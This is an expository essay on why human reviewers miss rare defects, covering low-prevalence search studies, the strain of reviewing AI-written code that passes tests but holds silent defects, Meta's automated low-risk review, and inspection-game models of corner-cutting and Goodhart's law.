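The match in d′ is partly luck. The ten volunteers together raised only about six false alarms at 2% prevalence, and if they had raised twelve, d′ would have been 3.5. The formulas also can't distinguish a stricter criterion from early quitting, because someone who looks at fewer objects will usually find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. The response times and eye movements help tell the two apart.

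The pattern holds across many experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion became stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals favored striking results, so 1.8 is probably too high.

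A stricter criterion can be sensible. If *p* is the prevalence and one miss does as much harm as *K* false alarms, the criterion that minimises the total harm is

c* = ln[(1 − p) / (p·K)] / d′

Applied to 1,000 items of which 20 are defective, with the volunteers' sensitivity, it gives these results.

| | c | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteers' criterion | 1.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
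| Fewest errors in total (K = 1) | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| A miss is ten times as harmful (K = 10) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.7 |

If the volunteers only wanted to make few errors, they were right to become stricter about reporting a tool as tools became rarer. But they went somewhat too far even by that standard, and much too far for anyone who cares much more about misses than false alarms. An employer who rewards accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad (K = 1), however much the misses harm other people.

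Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement also involves a change of criterion, meaning how willing people are to report a target. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1995 meta-analysis by See and others, which found that sensitivity fell during the session in most of 138 experimental conditions. In 2016 Thomson and others objected that false alarms in many of these tasks are already close to zero. They can't fall much further, so growing reluctance to report a target lowers only the detections, and the formulas wrongly show a loss of sensitivity. In 2022 Román-Caballero and others reanalysed a large data set that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, and instead found lapses, moments when people failed to respond at all. Short breaks should help with lapses, but they wouldn't necessarily make a reviewer more willing to reject.

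### Is it only haste?

Someone who has answered "no" to 50 displays in a row may press "no" again before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many misses at low prevalence were such slips. They gave another ten volunteers the same 1,400 displays and a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Misses without the key | Misses with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
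| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group missed 27% of the rarest targets before making corrections, a rate similar to the first group's. Of all corrections, 94% fixed a miss. The first group also slowed down after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them about the miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the target but answered too quickly.

Wolfe's laboratory repeated the test with realistic X-ray images of luggage. People could again correct their last answer, but this time they missed rare targets more often than common ones. A wrench among toys and birds is obvious as soon as someone looks at it, so a searcher who presses the wrong key is likely to notice the mistake. A weapon in a cluttered bag is harder to recognise, so a searcher who misses one is less likely to realise it and correct the answer.

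*Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008) found a similar division with simpler images. When people looked for a horizontal line among vertical ones, which stands out at once, making them wait before answering removed the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. The wait did not remove them when people looked for a T among Ls, which takes a search, and those misses seemed to come from stopping too soon. Most review work is more like the second task, so a button for undoing the last decision would probably catch only the slips.

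Slowing people down has also worked poorly in luggage searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe and others tried in 2007, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Of these, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Responding to the slowing experiment, Fleck and Mitroff argued that people who have to monitor their own speed are doing a second task while they search.

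Mind wandering may also explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. When their minds had wandered, they also took slightly longer to decide that no target was there, so a distracted reviewer could look careful in a log of time per item.

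The title overstates the evidence. The statistical model that best fitted the misses included mind wandering but no effect of rarity on how often minds wandered. It can therefore show that distracted people miss more, but not why people miss more when targets are rare. Other parts of the analysis did find that rarity increased mind wandering, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the effect of rarity on misses. People's reports of mind wandering may also be unreliable. Fleck and Mitroff found that people often notice when they have just missed something, and those who notice may be more likely to say their mind was elsewhere.

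### Screeners, radiologists and a phone game

Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that recruits who had just learned to search bags for the US government also missed more threats when threats were rare.

The best evidence from ordinary work comes from mammography. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The difficulty of the cases can't explain the gap, because both groups read the same ones. But the later session was also a test, which may have made the readers more careful.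 An earlier laboratory study by Gur and others in 2003 found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Experts may be less affected than students, or readers who know they are in an experiment may not behave as if disease were rare.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage for illegal items. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found these 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Unfamiliarity probably accounts for some of the difference, because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

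The game also shows that people respond to how common each kind of target is, not only to how often they find any target. Suppose 5% of reports in the insurance office are defective, but most of those have wrong totals and only one report in 2,000 has an invented invoice. The reviewer may stay alert to bad arithmetic and still miss the fraud.

Finding one defect can make it harder to find the next. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search" because they originally thought that people reading X-rays stopped looking once they were satisfied with what they had found. Two other explanations are that the searcher keeps looking for the same kind of target, and that keeping the first target in mind leaves less attention for the rest of the search. An eye-tracking study by Barach and others, cited in *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022), also found the effect in proofreading.

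A missed second defect does no harm if the first leads to a final rejection, but many reviewers send work back for correction. Suppose a claimant submits a report with a wrong total and an invented invoice. The reviewer returns it because of the total, the claimant corrects it, and the reviewer checks the correction. On this second pass, the reviewer may give the invoice less attention than if the report had had no visible faults.

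### From images to documents and code

Nearly all of these experiments used pictures that people judged within seconds. *Normal blindness* extends the explanation to proofreading, where typos are rare and the reader wants to finish, but it argues for this without a new test. The extension is plausible because a stricter criterion and early quitting both depend on how often the reader expects to find a typo. The results for food inspectors also fit, since they found more violations after visiting a place that had clearly got worse.

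The miss rates are unlikely to carry over from pictures to programs or contracts. Anyone who looks at the right spot in a picture can see a tool there, but a reviewer can read every line of a program or contract and still miss a fault in how two distant passages fit together. Quitting early may also do more damage with long items, because reviewers need time to get oriented in them.

Someone reading code may not show the steep early decline that Mackworth found. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and others in which people monitored between six and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their detection hardly declined, although they missed many signals throughout. Another experimenter found a sharper decline than usual with just three displays, so making a task more complex doesn't reliably prevent the decline.

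Feedback may matter more than the difference between pictures and text. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was much larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate how strong the effect is in reviewers' actual work.

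Without feedback, people can instead become quicker to flag borderline cases as clear ones become rarer. When Levari and others (2018) made threatening faces rarer, people began to call milder faces threatening. They did the same with unethical research proposals, a task closer to document review than luggage screening is. This effect could make a content moderator who seldom sees serious abuse stricter with borderline posts. But people in those experiments judged one short item at a time and didn't have to search for anything, so the result is weak evidence that reviewers would find a defect on page 40 of a long report.

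Some recent work has tried to use these influences to improve detection. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that both methods reduce the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that planted targets help, mainly in detecting targets of the same kind. False feedback tells people that they have missed targets when they haven't, which makes them more willing to report one. Many reviewers, by contrast, hear about their false alarms more often than their misses, which probably makes them more reluctant to reject.

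## Relying on visible checks when reviewing AI-written code

Code reviewers usually learn whether a change has passed its tests before they read it. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a "pull request", which lists the lines to add or remove and describes their purpose. Software then builds the changed program and runs automated tests, each of which gives the program a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Another programmer reads the change, comments on particular lines and asks for revisions until she is ready to approve or reject it. If she approves it, the author can merge it into the shared code.

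Passed tests are good evidence about the cases they cover but only a superficial sign that the rest of the code works, because a test covers only what somebody thought to check. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed reviewers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One reviewer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would almost always have disrupted how people viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Faults like this are silent defects, which visible checks do not reveal.

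### Why the queue has grown

Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Coding agents have reversed this. These AI systems take an instruction, edit the files, run the tests and try again if they fail, and they can write a thousand lines while a person reads a paragraph.

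*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in a typical change at Meta grew by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer was submitting about three times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

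*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of how reviewers respond to such growth. It tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged, and ten months later they had roughly done so. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

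| Share of changes with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers were doing more work than before, but more changes went without human review. If the starting shares hold for early 2025, reviewers then commented on 39 of every 100 changes, and 11 had no human review. By the end, 310 changes arrived for every 100 before. Reviewers commented on about 65 of those 310, and about 99 had no human review.

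About half of all changes got a human approval without a comment, at the start and at the end. These approvals don't prove that anyone skimmed, since a reviewer may have read carefully and found nothing. But the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while her silent approvals roughly doubled, and it would be odd if nearly all the extra changes needed no comment. Reviewers don't seem to have been less careful with AI-written changes in particular, since those drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author.

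A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that many reviewers don't fully understand the code they read (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, VentureBeat). Of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand. However, 58% said they understand a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and gains if readers believe human reviewers can't cope, though it had little reason to inflate the 82%.

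Evidence on how often agent-written code is reviewed in public projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes and found no recorded review for 61% of them and visible human participation in only 16%. However, some public projects have one owner and nobody else to review changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) counted by project, so that the largest ones would not dominate. It found that, among projects with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

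More projects are reviewing their changes, but not necessarily in depth. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source AI research projects were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the changes showed signs of AI. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

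### What overloaded reviewers report

Newman and colleagues chose most of their 24 interviewees because they had the heaviest review loads, and all of them had trouble keeping up. "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review," one said. In a follow-up survey of 2,590 developers at the same company, 47% of those asked said they more often fell short of the review they wanted to do than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said they fell short less often.

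Reviewers used to read less closely when a colleague's code usually worked, which was a sensible way to decide where to spend limited time. One interviewee said this no longer helps, because a reviewer can't tell how much of the code that colleague has read. In the survey, 49% said it had become more common for code authors to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said it had become less common.

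Only about 9% of the invited developers took the survey, and frustrated reviewers may have been more likely to respond. However, respondents didn't repeat every complaint from the interviews. Some interviewees were annoyed by authors who handled their comments badly, but survey respondents said this happened less often than before.

Experts who check AI-written reports describe a similar strain. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang, draws on a panel discussion with people from industry in New Zealand, so it reports impressions rather than measurements. Someone with little knowledge of a subject can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. In this account, the writer once did about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and now the split is reversed. Some reviewers "let it go" because they cannot keep up. Tate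 and Yang worry that burnt-out experts will leave and that their junior replacements will trust AI-written material more and approve it faster.

### Open-source maintainers and unsolicited changes

Maintainers of open-source software review changes from strangers, who can now produce them with almost no effort. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes the effect on DataFusion, a database project he helps maintain. Open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in less than three hours.

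In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects in the age of AI* (2026), Lamb writes that he used to feel he owed every contributor a review, because preparing a change took enough work to show commitment. He says many submissions now have long descriptions and plenty of tests but explain little about the problem they are meant to solve. Length and tests used to suggest that a contributor understood the problem, but an agent can produce both even when nobody understands it.

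An AI reviewer's approval can also become a surface feature that human reviewers rely on. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes only because a coding agent has done so. He now goes through approved changes before they are merged and often asks for clarification. One such change shrank from more than 1,200 lines of code and tests to 191. In another part of DataFusion, contributors had sent a series of patches that each handled one new kind of query and introduced bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began work on a general design. Lamb picked these examples, but a reviewer who checked only whether each patch worked on its own query would have had no reason to stop the series.

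In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming changes were low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third on large projects (Help Net Security, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026). The question grouped low-quality changes with AI-generated ones, so we can't tell from the answers how many were low quality.

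Maintainers in a hurry can also reject changes for superficial reasons. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined submissions that maintainers had labelled as low-value AI output. Maintainers typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason, and some of the reasons they gave amounted to the code looking AI-written. Some of these rejections may have been mistaken. The study can't show how many poor changes maintainers missed, because it covers only the ones they labelled.

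Better submissions will not solve the problem, because a detailed and credible report takes longer to deal with than obvious rubbish. The data-transfer tool curl used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws, but fewer than 5% of reports were real, according to Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*. Project lead Daniel Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026 because of the volume of worthless AI-written reports, the Linux news site LWN reported. By April, he said that such reports had stopped and that good ones, nearly all written with AI, kept increasing. In May, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that he was working more than ever.

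### An experiment with code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find silent defects when an agent writes the code. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each. The agent wrote a function directly into the file, and participants could then read and edit it, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it through automated checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

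Each participant did six tasks in two rounds, with one task of each of three kinds per round. In the first kind, the agent's code was correct. In the second, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. In the third, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. The order varied between participants. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had done.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have revealed very little about whether they had missed something.

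Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they resolved. But the ratings only helped in comparing the same person's checks, since people who generally rated themselves highly weren't necessarily more thorough than others.

### Where the checking broke down

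In one task, the agent had to add up what each member of a club owed, counting approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The defective version ignored refunds as well. If a member had been charged $50 and then refunded $50, the program would have returned $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge, which the program handled correctly, would not necessarily have exposed the fault. Participants needed to test a charge with a matching refund or notice the mistake in the code.

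The table uses this task to illustrate where participants stopped in the 43 cases they failed to resolve, across all six tasks.

| What participants did | Cases | What this would mean in the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 | Handing in the code once it passed |
| Made only generic checks | 23 | Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" the code |
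| Tested a relevant but unaffected requirement | 5 | Trying a cancelled charge |
| Exposed the defect but misread the result | 5 | Seeing $50 after a full refund and accepting it |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Realising that refunds were wrong and handing in faulty code anyway |

In 29 of the 43 cases, participants never tested anything specific to the task. Only five failures came from participants misreading evidence they had already produced. Misjudgement accounted for a much larger share of the lung nodules that radiologists missed.

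Telling participants to check more would probably have done little, because in 65 of the 71 cases they had already gone beyond the required checks. They did so equally often in both rounds, yet resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In the second round, their checks were better targeted and they were better at recognising what the results meant. Some participants suspected traps after seeing their first results, though practice may also have helped.

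An experiment in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) suggests that machine-written evidence may not fix this. An assertion is a statement about how a program should behave, such as "the total is never negative". Eighty-six programmers judged correct AI-written assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49% accuracy, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit. A reviewer who relies on an agent's assertions therefore has to check those assertions too.

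### How far the experiment can be generalised

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Much of this difference may be a result of finding the defect, since anyone who finds one has to correct the code and test it again before handing in the work. The differences between tasks also count against a simple link between time and resolving the defect. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task and resolved the defect 75% of the time. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task that merged overlapping class times, where the program wrongly joined classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 people resolved the defect. To measure the effect of extra time, an experimenter would have to set the time limits.

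A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a single correct task came in between. If one success is enough to restore trust, reviewers would be more careful for very little of a normal week. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, they call it suggestive. Participants resolved about 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure in a round, but that comparison is also weak because everyone had seen a failure by the second round.

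Most participants were also less expert than professional code reviewers. The six who rated themselves as beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, the 23 self-rated intermediate programmers 39% and the seven self-rated advanced programmers 57%, so professional reviewers might do better still. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Reviewers might catch more or fewer defects at work than in the experiment. One participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant, which would be less of a problem for someone reviewing a payment system. But a third of the tasks had silent defects, which is probably far more than most reviewers see, and people tend to miss more defects when they are rare. The participants also didn't have a long queue, so the experiment can't show what overload does. It does show that people will accept passed checks as sufficient even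 without a backlog and after a warning. The experiment had no human-written code for comparison, so it can't show that defects in AI-written code are harder to find.

### Changes that may not need a human reader

Missed defects don't prove that a person should read every line, and companies and projects disagree sharply about whether someone should. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human code review, and the Debian project, whose guidelines require it. Osmani argues that the right amount of human review depends on how much damage a fault would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. Relying on tests is reasonable for a developer working alone on a program with no users, but not for a team that handles other people's money.

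Meta has tried this approach at scale with a system called RADAR, which approves some low-risk changes without a human reviewer. It excludes sensitive code and uses a model to estimate how likely each change is to cause an incident. In most cases, an AI reviewer must then classify every part of the change as safe with at least 8 out of 10 confidence, and the change must pass automated checks. Some mechanical edits skip the AI review because an engineer has already approved the rule that generates them.

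By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed were a third as likely as other changes to need reversing and a fiftieth as likely to cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues also report a "330%" reduction in the median time to finish a change. Time cannot fall by more than 100%, and Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

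The comparison of incident rates is weak evidence about whether RADAR reviews better than people do, because RADAR picks the safest changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth of the rate among flagged changes, even if both groups got the same review. RADAR uses stricter limits and several other filters, so selection could account for much of the gap. A footnote provides more useful evidence. Domain experts examined all the incidents and judged that a human reviewer could not have detected any of them. This supports skipping human review for these particular changes, though the experts were judging after the fact.

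At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of merged changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, even as human review declined. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and defects can go unnoticed for a long time. By contrast, data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools to software companies, showed incidents per change rising by 243% as teams went from low to high AI use, according to Osmani. Neither result settles whether quality is falling at a typical company, and few companies could find out for themselves, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

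AI reviewers can also help people without replacing them, although they have biases of their own. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. But people who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up with the queue than people who didn't, probably because the busiest reviewers were the most likely to try it.

Programmers also learn how a system works by reading each other's changes. Adams and colleagues think Meta has lost little of this learning so far, because RADAR handles changes unlike those that people usually review, but they expect this may change as RADAR takes on more. People who stop reading routine changes will still have to judge the risky ones, and may know less about the surrounding code when they do.

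## How those under review respond to shallow checks

The calculations so far have mostly treated the share of defective items in the queue as given. But people who submit work notice what gets approved, and many adjust. Economists study this with the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to cut corners and the other decides whether to check.

Suppose repair firms send reports to an insurance office. A firm saves *g* by cutting corners on a report and loses *P* if the reviewer finds the defect. The reviewer skims every report and chooses which to check closely. A close check costs her *c* and finds a defect, if there is one, with probability *d*. Finding it avoids a loss of *L*.

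If the firms were always careful, the evaluator would have no reason to check. If she never checked, they would cut corners, which would give her a reason to start. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which she checks some of the time, the firms cut corners some of the time, and neither side can gain by changing how often it does so.

Let *y* be the share of reports she checks. Cutting corners saves a firm *g* and costs it *y·d·P* on average, so the firm has no preference either way when

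y = g / (dP)

Let *x* be the share of reports on which firms cut corners. A check costs her *c* and saves *x·d·L* on average, so she has no preference when

x = c / (dL)

The table uses *c* = 10, *L* = 200 and *g* = 5.

| | Corner-cutting rate | Inspection rate | Defects approved per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.9, *P* = 50 | 5.6% | 11% | 50 |
| *d* = 0.3, *P* = 50 | 16.7% | 33% | 150 |
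| *d* = 0.9, *P* = 100 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 53 |

When a check's chance of finding a defect drops from 0.9 to 0.3, corner-cutting triples, and so does the inspection rate needed to contain it. A firm that saves 5 by cutting corners and loses 50 if caught needs to face a 10% chance of getting caught, and the reviewer must do three times as many of the weaker checks to maintain that chance.

These figures assume that a weak check takes as long as a thorough one. If a weak check took a third of the time and found a third as many defects, corner-cutting would stay at 5.6%, because *c*/*d* would be the same. Weak checks do the most damage when the reviewer spends as long as before but looks in the wrong places.

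The result also depends on who bears the loss. If the company loses 200 from a missed defect but the reviewer loses only 20, checking isn't worthwhile for her until firms cut corners on 56% of reports, even with *d* at 0.9.

### When capacity falls short

Suppose the reviewer has time to check only 20% of reports. With *d* at 0.9, that is more than enough to deter firms from cutting corners, because they would lose 9 on average to save 5. With *d* at 0.3, the average loss is only 3, so every firm does better by cutting corners on every report. The reviewer would gain from checking more, but she has no time. Out of 1,000 reports, she finds 60 defects and approves the other 940 reports. At the equilibrium she would have found only about 17 defects, so here too a rising count would be a bad sign.

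The collapse is this sudden only because all the firms save the same amount. If their savings ranged evenly from 0 to 10, an average loss of 3 would still deter 30% of them. If *d* fell below 0.1, even checking every report wouldn't deter a firm that saves 5.

Overload can also sustain itself. Suppose the reviewer spots every defect but has time to write up only three rejections a day, and 60 firms each send one report. If three reports are defective, she rejects them all, and each firm that cut corners loses 50 to save 5. If all 60 are defective, each firm has a one-in-20 chance of losing 50, so it loses 2.5 on average to save 5. Cutting corners is profitable once more than 30 firms do it, so the same office could settle into a state where almost no reports are defective or one where almost all are. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, analyse similar shifts in law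 enforcement. They argue that if offenders are easy enough to deter, making punishment more likely can move a population to low offending, after which the authorities have fewer people to punish.

### Whether larger penalties help

In the last row of the table, the penalty has doubled, but firms cut corners just as often. The reviewer checks half as often, because a smaller chance of a larger loss deters firms equally well, and so slightly more defects get through. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in 1989, against the usual view that harsher punishment reduces it.

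People in a laboratory did not behave this way. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment in which 196 people played a version of the game for money. Half could steal from one another, and the rest could pay to inspect them and earn a reward for each theft they caught. Everyone played 15 rounds with a low penalty and 15 with a high one, and the order was reversed in half of the experiment. In theory, the high penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Both fell, and theft responded more strongly than inspection. Inspectors checked more than the theory predicts when penalties were high and less when they were low.

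Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people do not reason as strategically as the theory assumes. Inspectors with years of experience might behave more as the theory predicts. Still, the result is a good reason not to tell an office that penalties are useless.

People might also reach the equilibrium, or miss it, without reasoning strategically. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy others who have done better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles. When crime is rare, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so inspectors give it up, and crime grows until inspecting is worthwhile again. Over a full cycle, the average crime rate equals the equilibrium rate, and the penalty again makes no difference to it.

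In smaller populations, chance can wipe out one of the behaviours. Crime was then usually eliminated both by very high penalties and by penalties barely larger than the gain from crime, and it was most successful at penalties in between. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. If it was too rare for inspections to be worthwhile, inspectors stopped inspecting and crime took over. This is worrying for review teams, which are often small and often face few defects. But a behaviour that dies out in this model can never return, whereas a real reviewer can start checking again after a scandal.

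### When inspections teach people what to hide

So far *d* has depended only on the reviewer. Heyes (1994) pointed out that an inspected firm may also be able to influence how likely an inspection is to expose it. A firm that lowers *d* benefits in two ways, because each check is less likely to catch it and the office needs more checks to deter it.

A randomised trial in Chile measured how fish vendors responded to inspections. The government bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, had inspectors visit a random selection of street markets during the ban and sent researchers posing as shoppers to see what vendors would sell them. Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. When the count included hake that vendors had hidden or passed off as legal stock, the reduction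 was 13.0 points and could have been due to chance. The shoppers saw vendors concealing fish, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show how much of the trade moved out of sight.

An information campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake reduced open sales by 13.3 points and all sales, including hidden ones, by 13.1 points, since vendors have little reason to hide fish that customers don't want.

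Inspections on a predictable schedule worked less well than unpredictable ones. More surprisingly, frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute this to vendors learning the system's weaknesses faster when inspections were more frequent. In terms of the game, a higher inspection rate lowered *d*, and deterrence depends on the product of the two.

### Effort moves to what the reviewer measures

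A firm can take advantage of a shallow check without hiding anything, by working hard on whatever the reviewer looks at and neglecting the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this happens when a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure.

In their model, a worker divides time between tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total time. People will do a certain amount of work without any reward, and up to that point they don't mind which task they do. If the employer pays for measured results on one task, only time spent on that task earns anything, so the worker moves all their time to it. In one of their examples, a builder renovates a house, and the owner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract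 pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

Approval rewards work that the reviewer can see. Suppose a firm has ten hours to spend on a report. Each hour spent on presentation adds four percentage points to the chance of approval. Each hour spent checking the figures adds six points if the reviewer reads them, and nothing if she doesn't. If she reads the figures in every report, the firm does best to spend all ten hours on them. If she reads them in only half of reports, an hour on the figures adds three points on average, so the firm does best to spend all its time on presentation. The two uses of time are equally effective when she reads the figures in two thirds of reports. In practice, firms would shift their effort more gradually, because the tenth hour of polishing achieves less than the first and many people care whether their figures are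 right.

The builder's fixed fee has no close equivalent in review, since an office that approved every report regardless would not be reviewing them.

The same model applies to reviewers whose employers count decisions. In the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025), nearly 50 US patent examiners said in focus groups that they put the number of applications they reviewed ahead of quality, and that the office paid more attention to volume. This is a small sample of the office's thousands of examiners, though GAO had found the same emphasis on output in 2016.

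Measuring part of a job does not always harm the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measured task is more worthwhile if doing it makes the unmeasured task easier. A firm that has to list every invoice in order may notice that one is missing. But writing a confident summary takes time and does not make the figures more accurate.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. One reason, according to the multitask model, is that people put effort into the measure instead of into what it was meant to measure.

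In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 reports, 50 are defective. Careless firms also tend to be untidy, so 70% of the defective reports are untidy, against 10% of the sound ones. The untidy pile then contains 35 defective reports and 95 sound ones. It is 27% defective, against 5% for the whole queue, so a reviewer with little time is right to start there. Then every firm learns that untidy reports get a closer look and buys formatting software. If only 2% of the defective reports and 2% of the sound ones are now untidy, the pile shrinks to one defective report and 19 sound ones. That is 5% defective, the same as the whole queue, so tidiness no longer helps the reviewer find defective reports.

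If she checks only the untidy reports and finds every defect in them, the chance of catching a given defect falls from 70% to 2%. It took a 10% chance to deter the firms in the inspection game, so her checks no longer deter anyone, even though no firm has done anything wrong by formatting its reports.

### Polish, volume and repeat submissions

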